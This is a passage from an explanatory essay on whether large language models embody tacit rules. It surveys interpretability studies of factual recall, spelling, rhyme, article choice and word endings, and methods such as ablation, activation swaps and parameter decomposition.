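For each of eight examples of a relation, they calculated how a small change in each number in s would change each number in o when the real model processes the prompt. W is the average of these eight tables of derivatives, so the map needed no training. If the model treated each musician in its own way, a map made from eight of them would be unlikely to work for the rest.

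They measured each map's faithfulness, which is how often it predicts the same next token as the full model for new subjects. They also measured its causality, which is how often it can be used to change the model's answer. To make the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar, they ran the map backwards to calculate which change in his vector should produce "guitar", made that change inside the model and checked the output.

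In GPT-J, the maps' faithfulness was more than 60% for almost half of the 47 relations the researchers tried. Across all relations, faithfulness averaged 59% and causality averaged 81%. The table shows the range for each of four relations when the researchers varied the wording of the prompt.

| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 92–93% | 96–97% |
| Capital of a country | 84–87% | 92–94% |
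| Sport of a professional player | 78–81% | 90% |
| Occupation of a person | 41–46% | 55–58% |

The wording made little difference, so the maps capture something that holds across both subjects and phrasings. Editing a single fact could not show this. The scores cover only the first token of each answer and only facts that the model gets right.

GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of dozens of companies, but neither these maps nor any of the alternatives exceeded 6% faithfulness on this relation. The maps did worst when the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode in this simple form at one layer. Facts that look similar can evidently depend on different kinds of processing.

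Even with a shared map, the model must also store each fact. When the researchers applied the maps to the subjects' original embeddings, faithfulness was low, so earlier layers must first add the information that Miles Davis played the trumpet. That fact can't be inferred from facts about other musicians. The model may, however, use the same step for every musician to pick out the instrument from everything else in the musician's vector.

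That step can remain available when the model's answer is wrong. The researchers twice told GPT-J that the capital of England is Oslo and had it complete the sentence a third time. On 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model ranked the correct answer first only 2% of the time. The maps, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first 54% of the time. These prompts suggest that a component can be present while other influences keep the behaviour from conforming to the rule, just as behaviour can conform to a rule without an underlying component.

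Later studies support parts of this account. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear map can convert a subject's vector directly into the model's representation of the answer word, and that this works much better in the middle and late layers than at the input embeddings. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) compares 70 relations in eleven models and links linear encoding to what a model can generalise after further training. But the maps don't seem to follow one overall scheme. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to predict the map for a new relation from the maps for others. The method generalised only to a limited extent, which the paper attributes to the number and diversity of possible relations.

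The matrix W summarises the combined effect of many layers and isn't stored anywhere in the model, so even a map that fits is not a component of the model. Hernandez and colleagues also changed the subject's vector, not the processing that the map describes. To apply Davies's test, researchers could use half of the musicians to identify the attention heads and hidden units that contribute most to the map for instruments, and then silence those heads and units. If they are a causal common factor, the model should no longer be able to name the instruments of the other half, but should still be able to name those musicians' birthplaces.

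## Pronunciation and word endings in large language models

The networks that learned to read English aloud received words as letters. Most large language models receive tokens instead, so "bin" and "bus", if each is a single token, have no more in common at the input than "bin" and "tree". No input unit stands for B, so we can't look for a letter-sound rule in the connections from such a unit. The input resembles List's memory, with a separate entry for each word. Some words have several entries, because "bin" and "Bin" can be different tokens.

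A rule about B could still begin one step later, in the embedding layer, if the vectors of all words that start with B shared a property. The model's design doesn't supply this syntactic structure, so training would have to create it from text.

### Spelling in the token vectors

Training leaves some information about letters in a model's token embeddings. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) found that the embedding layers of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each held enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. The probes generally performed better on larger models.

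Some of this success came from word length, because a long token is more likely to contain any given letter. When Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, compared only tokens of similar length, accuracy for GPT-J fell from 88% to 84%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained small models on altered text to find out where the information about letters comes from. With normal text, a probe of one such model reached 66.7%. When they replaced each token with its own random string throughout the text, so that "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer looked alike, accuracy fell to 53.8%. Much of the information therefore seems to arise because words with related meanings often have similar spellings.

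Spelling a word also requires knowing the order of its letters. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, had four models spell out tokens of five letters or more, and Llama 3 8B got 94% of them right. In three of the models, a probe of the embeddings could identify the first letter more than 80% of the time, but it did worse at each later position. The later letters became almost fully recoverable only in the upper layers, as the model wrote out the spelling.

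These results don't show that the vectors of words beginning with B share a simple property. Hiraoka and Inui had to use a nonlinear probe because a linear one couldn't extract the letters. Even if researchers can recover this information with a probe, the model may not use it.

Designers can supply the missing property. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes models that add a code for a token's first sixteen bytes, roughly its first sixteen letters, to its usual vector. Words that begin with B then share part of their input, much as LOG and GLAD do in the reading network of Plaut and colleagues. These models did better on spelling and on standard benchmarks, whereas Itzhak and Levy had found that adding spelling information made almost no difference to training.

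### Rhymes in Llama 3.2

English spelling is an unreliable guide to rhyme. "Night" rhymes with "kite", but "cough" doesn't rhyme with "tough". Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, tested whether probes could recognise rhyming pairs whose last three letters differ. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best probe was right 80% of the time, and 85% when they put slashes between the letters so that the model received each letter separately. Ordinary tokens therefore hide some information about sound, but not all of it.

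McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, intervened on the language model Llama 3.2 1B. They first trained a linear probe to predict which of 44 English phonemes a word contains from the 2,048 numbers in the word's embedding. It was correct for about 96% of single-token words. The same kind of probe reached 42% when trained on random vectors, which contain no information about sound. The 42% suggests that the probe memorised some words or that the scoring was lenient, so the gap between the two figures is better evidence than the 96% alone.

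The probe gives each phoneme a direction in the embedding space. To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers asked it for words that rhyme with a given word and changed that word's embedding E to

E + c(μ − ξ),

where ξ is the direction for the word's own vowel, μ is the direction for another vowel, and c sets the strength of the change. For "leet", which rhymes with "meet", they replaced the vowel with the one in "bet". As c increased, the model's suggestions tended to change from words with the old vowel to words with the new one. The change wasn't always clean. When they moved "store" slightly towards the vowel in "bet", the model suggested words with the vowel in "meet".

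They then looked for the parts of the model that carry information about a word's sound to the answer. The model's first choice was "keen" when a prompt asked for rhymes with "clean", and "back" when a prompt asked for rhymes with "track". They swapped the activity of one part at a time between such prompts and measured how far the model's preference moved from one answer to the other. Attention head 13 in layer 12 moved it by 0.48 on average, where 1 would be a complete change. The next most influential part scored 0.19.

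McLaughlin and colleagues call this a "phoneme mover head". At the position where the model answers, the head attends to the word to be rhymed, and its output raises the scores of tokens that sound similar. For "plush", these include an Arabic token for the sound "sh", and for "clean", a Hindi token for "een". These tokens share no letters with the English words, so the head's output can't reflect only spelling. In a sample of 100 prompts, the model had a correct rhyme among its ten most likely answers 55 times, and the head promoted similar sounds in all 55 cases. In another 25 cases, the head promoted similar sounds but the model didn't produce a correct rhyme.

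The ablation results are less clear. When the researchers silenced this head and two others with nearly the same attention pattern, the model could no longer give a rhyme as a single token. It usually gave an answer in two pieces, such as "l" and "ush", and only some of these answers rhymed. When any one of the three heads was left intact, the model could still give a rhyme as a single token. So no single head is necessary, and even without all three, the model has another way to produce some rhymes.

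The researchers also compared the model's vowels with the International Phonetic Alphabet's vowel chart, which arranges vowels by tongue position (front or back) and how open the mouth is. They reduced the head's outputs for 5,742 words to a few main dimensions and placed the phoneme directions on the resulting map. Front vowels tended to lie on one side and back vowels on the other, and within each group the vowels were mostly in order of openness. But /a/, an open front vowel, lay near the closed vowels, and the vowel in "bit" was further forward than on the standard chart. The researchers suspect that these differences arise because the vowels often occur in diphthongs, which combine two vowel sounds. Like the tree of NETtalk's hidden patterns, the map shows only which sounds the model represents as similar.

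Other studies intervene on rhymes in verse. *What's the plan?* (2026) steers models from one family of rhymes to another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) switches off the features for one rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line and strengthens those for another. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a model where a probe can recover the coming rhyme from those where swapping in activity from another poem changes it. These experiments examine when a model selects a rhyme, not how it relates letters to sounds.

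### Stored pronunciations in a common format

The rhyming study doesn't show that Llama has letter-sound rules. Each single-token word has its own vector, and training could have stored each pronunciation separately in that word's vector. But the model seems to store these pronunciations in a common format. If words with the same vowel share a direction and the same heads respond to it, the model could have one mechanism for using the vowel even if it learned the sound of each word separately. GPT-J's knowledge of musicians and their instruments seemed to be organised in a similar way.

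Chinese shows that sounds can have this common format without letter-sound rules. Most Chinese characters give little indication of their pronunciation, although some contain a partial clue. A syllable has a tone and a final, usually with an initial consonant before the final. Ji, Hu and Hu (2026), in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, asked the model Qwen2.5 7B for a character with the same initial as one pronounced "jí". When they added a vector for the difference between initial j and initial l, characters that begin with l became more likely. They tested six such changes on characters they hadn't used to construct the vectors, and between 76% and 85% of those characters also became more likely. The vectors therefore apply to a whole class of sounds, although the model can't have derived most of the pronunciations from the characters' written forms.

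The same study shows why intervention is needed as well as probing. Probes identified a character's tone well even from its embedding, but steering the tone had a much weaker effect (0.16 on the researchers' measure) than steering initials (0.52) or finals (0.40). The models also did poorly at telling apart characters that differed only in tone. Qwen2.5 models without audio training scored between 51% and 56%, close to chance, and even DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 73%.

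To find a letter-sound rule in an English model, researchers would need words whose pronunciation the model couldn't have stored. They could give it invented words that span several tokens, such as "bint", and look for a component that supplies the /b/ in every word that begins with B. McLaughlin and colleagues used only words that fit into one token.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

A stronger case for a tacit rule comes from the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on sound rather than spelling ("an hour" but "a university"). In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of words whose first letter predicts the right article, then tested it on exceptions. It got all 41 right in Llama 3.2 3B, 39 of 41 in Qwen2.5 3B and 49 of 50 in Gemma 3 1B. After they removed the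 classifier's direction from the embeddings, a new classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation, so nearly all the recoverable information lay along that one direction.

They then created 500 artificial tokens for each model. Each token had a random vector that resembled those of real words, except that the researchers chose its position along the direction. They put the token into a Chinese sentence and had the model translate the sentence into English. Chinese has no articles, so the model couldn't copy one. As they moved the token from the average position for consonants to the average for vowels, the model's preference changed from "a" to "an".

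A model writes the article before the noun, so it needs some indication of which noun is coming. Kim and Lee could predict the noun from the model's activity just before the article. In late layers, the right noun was among the five most likely about 90% of the time. When they changed the corresponding direction in that activity, the model switched articles in 84% to 90% of cases at the most effective layer. The same direction affects the choice of article for many different nouns, as Davies requires of a causal common factor. Artificial tokens had similar effects in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, but Kim and Lee don't claim that the models apply a symbolic rule.

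Yet the direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect when Kim and Lee asked the models whether an artificial noun began with a consonant or a vowel sound. This fits Evans's view that tacit knowledge serves only one purpose. A simpler explanation is that the direction may represent which article a word takes rather than how it sounds, since Kim and Lee labelled words by their use in Wikipedia text, not by their recorded pronunciations. The model could have learned which article to use separately for "hour" and "apple" and still use one mechanism to produce it. The artificial nouns can't show whether the direction represents sound, because the researchers chose each noun's position along it instead of leaving the model to work it out from a spelling. It would help to test whether the direction also affects other tasks that depend on initial sounds, such as alliteration.

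### "-ity" or "-ness"

Word endings offer another way to distinguish rules from stored examples. In English, "available" becomes "availability" but "selfish" becomes "selfishness". Adjectives in -able regularly take -ity and those in -ish take -ness, but adjectives in -ive and -ous vary between the two. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to study GPT-J, whose training data are public.

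They invented fifty adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the training data. They then used twelve prompts to compare the probabilities GPT-J gave to each adjective's two possible nouns, such as "friquishness" and "friquishity".

Hofmann and colleagues also trained two simpler models on real pairs of adjectives and nouns from the same data. The rule model finds features that words have in common, forms rules of varying generality and applies the most reliable rule that fits the new word. The analogy model compares the new word with all the stored adjectives without forming rules, adds up its similarity to those that take each ending, and chooses the ending with the higher total. Each model had two versions, one that counts each word once and one that counts every occurrence,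 so that frequent words have more influence. The table shows how often each version made the same choice as GPT-J.

| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

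For the regular endings, all four versions made identical choices. For the variable ones, the analogy model that counts every occurrence matched GPT-J's choices most often. Its advantage was statistically reliable for -ous, but for -ive it wasn't reliably better than the rule model that counts every occurrence. It still only approximates GPT-J, differing on about three words in ten.

The tie on regular endings follows from how the analogy model works. Suppose a new adjective has similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 to three stored adjectives. If all three take -ness, the total is 1.7 for -ness and 0 for -ity. The model would choose -ness for any positive similarities, so it behaves exactly as if it had the rule "add -ness". If the most similar adjective takes -ity instead, the totals are 0.9 for -ity and 0.8 for -ness, so the model chooses -ity, whereas a rule based on the majority of these words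 would still give -ness. For another new adjective, less similar to the exception, the analogy model could choose -ness. Which stored words are closest matters only when there are exceptions. Similarly, the look-up network that needed two matching letters pronounced BIN correctly without a component for B.

Hofmann and colleagues therefore tested the regular endings another way, by comparing common nouns (more than 100 occurrences in the training data) with rare ones (ten or fewer). They argue that GPT-J should be equally confident about both if it formed regular nouns by rule without storing them. It was more confident about the common ones for every ending, even -ish and -less, and the effect was larger where -ity and -ness compete more. They conclude that GPT-J uses no rules for any of these endings.

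The evidence counts against a rule in the study's sense, a symbolic statement of a pattern, but it doesn't exclude a tacit rule in Davies's sense. GPT-J could have a component that favours -ness after every adjective in -ish, plus stored information about particular words that strengthens this preference in "selfishness". GPT-J would then answer more confidently for frequent words, even though the same component contributed to every answer. The study tests only behaviour, so it can't distinguish this arrangement from pure analogy. If there is such a component, silencing it should weaken GPT-J's preference for -ness even after invented adjectives in -ish.

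Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the nouns. The analogy model that counts each word once matched their choices best, at 76% for -ive and 64% for -ous. GPT-J matched 63% and 50% of their choices, and GPT-4 matched 44% and 40%. The researchers think people generalise from how many different words follow a pattern, while the language models give too much weight to how often each word occurs. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may differ.

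### Plurals and verbs

Much of the work on inflection, the changes to words that mark number or tense, also tests only behaviour. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compares people and language models on plurals of invented words in several languages. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) examines Spanish verbs such as "poner" (to put), where "pongo" (I put) shares its irregular stem with "ponga" and the other subjunctive forms. These models process words letter by letter, so tokens that hide the spelling can't explain why they generalise differently from people.

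*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) instead tests groups of attention heads inside a model. On basic sentences, 12 heads reached 65% accuracy, close to the full model's 70%. For irregular verbs, it took 85 more heads to reach 82%, compared with 93% for the full model. GPT-2 might handle exceptions with additional heads, just as the small network used a separate hidden unit for BAM. If so, disabling the 85 added heads should lower accuracy on irregular verbs but not on regular ones.

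## Dividing a network's weights into components

Attention heads, hidden units and layers are convenient places to look for a rule because a network's design already separates them. But training doesn't force a rule to occupy exactly one of these parts. A rule may use pieces of several heads, and each head may also serve other rules. Looking at single connections doesn't solve the problem, because *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that one weight can take part in many computations. A causal common factor in a large network may therefore be a part that the design doesn't separate, and researchers have to find its boundaries before they can test it.

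### Three features in two dimensions

One cause of this overlap is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature here is anything the network represents about its input, such as the presence of a month's name. Suppose a layer has two hidden units but has to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction that lies 120° from the other two:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

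The hidden activity is the sum of the directions of the features present, and each feature's output unit uses that feature's direction as its weights. When only feature 1 is present, its output unit receives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the other two receive −0.5 each. Every pair of features interferes by the same amount because their directions are 120° apart, and the cosine of 120° is −0.5. If an output unit's activity equals its total input when that is positive and is 0 otherwise, each feature on its own activates only its own output unit.

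Features are harder to recover when they occur together. If features 1 and 2 both occur, each of their output units gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so both register at half strength. If all three features occur, their directions add up to (0, 0), so the network loses them all. This interference matters little if features are rare. Two or more features occur together in about 3 inputs in 10,000 if each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, compared with half of all inputs if each occurs in half of them.

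Networks can learn such arrangements in training, without a designer building them in. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that has to pass its inputs through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. When few features are present at a time, the directions it learns often form a regular polygon.

With three features, neither hidden unit belongs to just one feature. Removing the first unit eliminates feature 1 and weakens the other two from 1 to 0.75. Removing the second leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable, since both of their output units receive 0.25 for either one. The weights along the routes from the input for feature 1 to the output for feature 2 combine to −0.5. This is a side effect of fitting three features into two hidden units, but it could be mistaken for a rule that feature 1 counts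 against feature 2.

The part for each feature is still easy to find here because it consists of the two connections that leave the feature's input unit, as in the small network that sent B and D through shared hidden units. In a deep network, however, a layer's input is itself a mixture of overlapping directions, so no input unit identifies a feature's connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls weights the most natural parts for a description that holds in every context, because they determine each unit's direct effect on another. But it adds that we can't interpret the weights directly, since a unit's activity contributes to several features at once.

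### Parts that take over after an ablation

Even if we knew where a component was, removing it might not reveal its role. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the Hydra effect, in which later layers of a language model compensate after researchers ablate an attention layer.

We can build the effect into a reading network. Suppose the letter B turns on a relay unit, which turns on /b/. A backup unit with a threshold of 0.5 receives 1 from B and −1 from the relay. It also sends 1 to /b/ when it is on. In the intact network, the relay cancels B's effect on the backup, so the backup is always off. If we remove the relay, the backup receives 1 and comes on, and all 25 B-strings keep their first sound. From this ablation, we might conclude that the relay does nothing, although it was the common factor for all 25 strings in the intact network.

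Removing the relay while holding the backup at its usual activity of 0 instead makes all 25 B-strings lose their first sound. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse* points out that a part may seem far less important in an ablation than in an experiment that prevents other parts from compensating.

Simple duplication can also hide a common factor. This may have happened in Llama 3.2, which could still give a rhyme as a single token as long as any one of three similar attention heads was intact.

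### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough experiments would leave only one explanation of how a network works, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, which should come on when exactly one input is on.

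Several procedures, each with different intermediate steps, can determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One checks that at least one input is on and that the two are not both on. Another checks whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first.

The researchers first looked for circuits, sub-networks that perform a task without the rest of the network. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that answered perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "both" or "at least one". They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

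The number is so large partly because one unit's activity can fit several logic gates. Suppose a hidden unit's activity is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. The unit detects "at least one" if we count 0.5 as "on", and "both" if we count it as "off". Later units may rule out one of these readings, but often they don't.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate procedures and searching for groups of units whose activity matched the procedures' intermediate steps, even after interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

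When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of interpretations in the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four functions.

Some of this variety is another form of redundancy. If two connections from B to /b/ are each strong enough to turn on /b/, then each alone is a perfect circuit, and so is the pair. That makes three circuits, although both connections help turn on /b/ in the intact network. A circuit that works alone shows what would be enough to produce the behaviour, but Davies's condition concerns what actually produces it. A part that belongs to all 85 circuits would be a better candidate for meeting that condition, because the network can't answer every case correctly without it.

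The rival interpretations are more troubling because they extend Quine's puzzle about the two grammars to the network's internal workings. Two procedures fit both the network's answers and the activity of its units.

### Mappings that fit almost any network

Researchers often try to work out which procedure a network uses by swapping part of its activity between inputs. Suppose we think the hidden layer of a reading network has a variable for the first letter. We run the network on BIN and DUS, then replace the part of BIN's activity that stands for B with the part of DUS's activity that stands for D. If we are right, the network should output "din". Since the variable may not be confined to particular units, we first recode the activity with a mapping, then make the swap and reverse the mapping.

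Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under certain assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm for its task if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. Passing this test would then not show which algorithm the network uses. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input, and that for any given output, each layer has some pattern of activity that can produce it.

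This can happen in the look-up network with 125 hidden units. When the input is BIN, only the unit for BIN is active. A mapping can translate this pattern into the list (B, I, N), replace B with D, and translate (D, I, N) into the pattern for DIN. The network then produces "din", and the same method works for every pair of strings. But the division into letters comes from the mapping, since the network has a separate unit for each string.

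Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, had learned the task. Yet with a flexible mapping, the swaps worked perfectly in all the models before training, when their weights were random.

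The choice of mapping also affects where a variable seems to be. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, swaps became much less successful in the third layer when the researchers used linear mappings, which only rotate or reflect the activity, but not when they used nonlinear mappings. With only the linear mappings, we might have concluded that the variable was no longer in that layer.

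One remedy is to require the mapping to be linear. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the success of linear mappings followed the model's own progress on the task much more closely. Another is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible mapping on names that they hadn't used to find it, it failed. Their theorem guarantees only that a mapping exists, and they describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. But they know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be, and even the linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

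A linear swap can succeed even in our look-up network, where no single hidden unit serves all the B-strings. To change B to D, we can subtract 0.04 from each of the 25 hidden units for B-strings and add 0.04 to each of the 25 for D-strings. If the input is BIN, the sound /b/ then receives 1 − 25 × 0.04 = 0, and /d/ receives 25 × 0.04 = 1. The changes to /i/ and /n/ cancel out, so each still receives 1, and the network outputs "din". A successful swap shows that later layers respond to a difference between patterns. To find out whether one mechanism produced that difference in every case, we also have to examine the weights.

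### Whether one explanation has to win

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to their findings, including the pragmatic view that more than one explanation is acceptable as long as each helps us predict or control the network. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The clock and pizza accounts of addition may be related in a similar way.

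For those who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter standards, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out any part of the network. They doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, because it seems arbitrary to reject one for having one more unit than another. They accept that their results might not apply to large language models, but think someone would need to show why not. A larger network that they trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

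The pragmatic response doesn't fully answer Quine, because a claim of tacit knowledge is about what causes the behaviour, not just which description is useful. But Davies's test doesn't require a unique account of the whole network. We could be certain that one set of connections supplies the /b/ in all 25 B-strings without knowing which logic gates the other units implement. Rival explanations may also predict different results for experiments that nobody has tried. The two small networks that pronounced BAM as an exception gave the same results when we cut the connection from B, but different results when we only weakened it.

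### Rules from groups of similar weights

In 1991 the computer scientists Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published a method for reading rules from a network's weights. It describes each unit by a rule of the form "if at least N of these M conditions hold, turn on". To find the rule, it groups the unit's incoming weights by size, replaces each weight with the average of its group and discards groups that don't affect the result.

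Suppose a unit has a threshold of 3.5 and six inputs with weights of 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The three small weights can raise the total by at most 0.3 or lower it by at most 0.1, so they never decide whether the unit comes on. The three large weights average 2, so any two of their inputs give about 4, which exceeds the threshold, but one gives only about 2. The unit therefore follows the rule "at least 2 of these 3".

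Towell and Shavlik applied the method to networks they had built from hand-written rules and then trained, for example to recognise particular sites in DNA. Each unit started with a known meaning, so the extracted rules were readable as long as training hadn't changed that meaning much. In a network with superposition, each condition in such a rule would be a mixture of features.

An N-of-M rule can also describe a unit accurately without revealing a common factor. In the look-up network that needs only two matching letters, every hidden unit follows the rule "at least 2 of 3". The method would extract 125 rules from this network, one for each string, but no rule for initial B.

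### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition is a recent method that doesn't assume that single units have meanings. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights. The motivation, given in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), is that if training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, it makes sense to look for them there and not only in the activity that the weights produce.

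The method splits a network's weights into components. Each component assigns a number to every weight, usually 0 for most of them, and the numbers assigned to a weight add up to its actual value. A weight can therefore be divided among several components. Braun and colleagues want the components to be faithful (they add up to the original weights), minimal (the network needs as few as possible for each input) and simple.

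The network with three features in two dimensions shows why all three requirements are necessary. The weights from the features to the first hidden unit are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and those to the second are 0, 0.87 and −0.87. We can divide these six weights into components in several ways that all add up exactly to the original weights. A component's rank, in the last column, is the number of independent directions it uses. The edits to GPT's stored facts, for example, had rank one.

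| Way of dividing the weights | Number of components | Components needed for feature 1, 2 or 3 | Rank of each component |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component for all the weights | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| One for each hidden unit | 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 |
| One for each feature | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Only the division by features satisfies all three requirements. The single component isn't simple, and the division by hidden units isn't minimal, because features 2 and 3 each need both units. Standard ways of splitting a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, can't find the division by features, because they produce at most one component per independent direction in the matrix, and this matrix has only two.

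Braun and colleagues turned the requirements into a training procedure, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which trains the components and leaves the original network unchanged. One penalty grows with the difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. For minimality, the procedure estimates how much each component affects the output for a given input, runs the network with only the most influential ones, and penalises any difference from the original output. A third penalty discourages components that use many directions or layers.

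On small networks where there was good reason to expect a particular answer, the method found one component for each feature, both with five features in two dimensions and with forty features in ten. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were too short, at 89.3% of the right length in the first case and 93.5% in the second.

In another test, a network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 hidden units, so most units contributed to several functions. The procedure found a component for each function. The researchers then removed half of the components at random. The output for a given input changed a great deal when the relevant component was removed and little when it was kept. The separation was imperfect, because some components also computed part of a second function.

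### Ablating components in every combination

The original procedure was expensive, because every component was as large as the whole network. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many components an input should need, and a poor guess spoiled the result. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. They split each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces, which they call subcomponents:

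W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to a direction v and writes its result in a direction u. Pieces that always work together can later form a larger component.

For each input, a small additional network estimates every piece's causal importance, g, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the piece stays intact. If g is 0, then m can be anything from 0 to 1, so the program may remove the piece completely, partly or not at all. One penalty applies if the output differs from that of the original network, and another applies to high values of g. The program can therefore lower a piece's importance only if the network works without it, whatever happens to the other unimportant pieces.

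This resembles Davies's test, except that researchers don't start with a rule. The procedure proposes a component and identifies the inputs for which the network needs it. Researchers can then check whether those inputs are the ones some rule covers.

The requirements would favour different divisions of our two networks for 125 strings. In the direct network, the connection from B to /b/ would be one component, and each string would need three, one for each letter. This network could not be divided into one component for each string. Each of the 25 components for B-strings would have to carry more than 0.5 from B to /b/ on its own, so together they would add up to more than 12.5, while the actual weight is 1. In the look-up network, one component is enough for each string, whereas a division by letters would need three to pronounce BIN. The requirements would therefore favour 125 components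 for the look-up network, none of them for B.

However, the procedure may overlook some of the connections that produce an output. If two connections are each enough to turn on /b/, it can give one an importance of 1 and the other an importance of 0, even though both are helping to turn it on.

On the toy networks with superposition, the new procedure recovered the right components with almost no error in length. It also succeeded when the researchers inserted a layer that copied its two inputs. The procedure had 20 pieces available for each matrix but correctly used only two for the copying layer. Methods that decompose activity instead of weights often divide such a layer into ever finer features when they are allowed more features. The new procedure avoids this because its pieces must add up to the original weights.

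The two procedures gave different results for the network with 100 functions. Both found a separate component for each function in the weights leading into the hidden units. In the weights leading out, the earlier procedure found about one component per function, while the stochastic procedure found 50 pieces that nearly all worked together on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these pieces as one large component. They had been unsure which result to expect, but they think the earlier one came from a poor guess about how many components were active.

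If they are right, each function has its own common factor in the connections into the hidden units, but all 100 share one in the connections out. Davies's question would then have different answers for two parts of one small network. The disagreement also shows that a decomposition can look convincing and still be wrong, even in a network simple enough for researchers to have expectations about it.

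### From toy networks to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters trained on a large collection of text. Earlier work had applied the stochastic procedure to at most one layer of a small GPT-2 model.

The adversarial version replaces random ablations with a search for the combination of removals that does the most damage, because random removals can miss serious problems. Suppose the procedure has wrongly labelled 100 pieces as unimportant. Fifty raise an output's total by 0.02 each, and fifty lower it by 0.02 each. If we remove each piece with a probability of one half, the effects largely cancel and the total typically changes by about 0.1. If we remove only the fifty that raise the total, it falls by 1. The adversarial search would find that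 combination. This version also adds a component to each matrix to hold any difference between the matrix and the sum of its other components, so that all the components together sum exactly to the matrix.

Many of the pieces in the attention layers span several heads, so a search for one head with one job would have missed them. One piece responds to some copula verbs (the class that includes "is" and "seems"), and together with another piece it detects "it" followed by such a verb. Another pair has a largely overlapping role, so some redundancy remains. The researchers also used what they learned about the pieces to change by hand how the model predicts emotions.

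These pieces are better candidates for component processors than the artificial features in the trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they are parts of the model's actual weights. For a given number of active parts, the decomposition also reproduced the small model's behaviour more accurately than methods that use such features.

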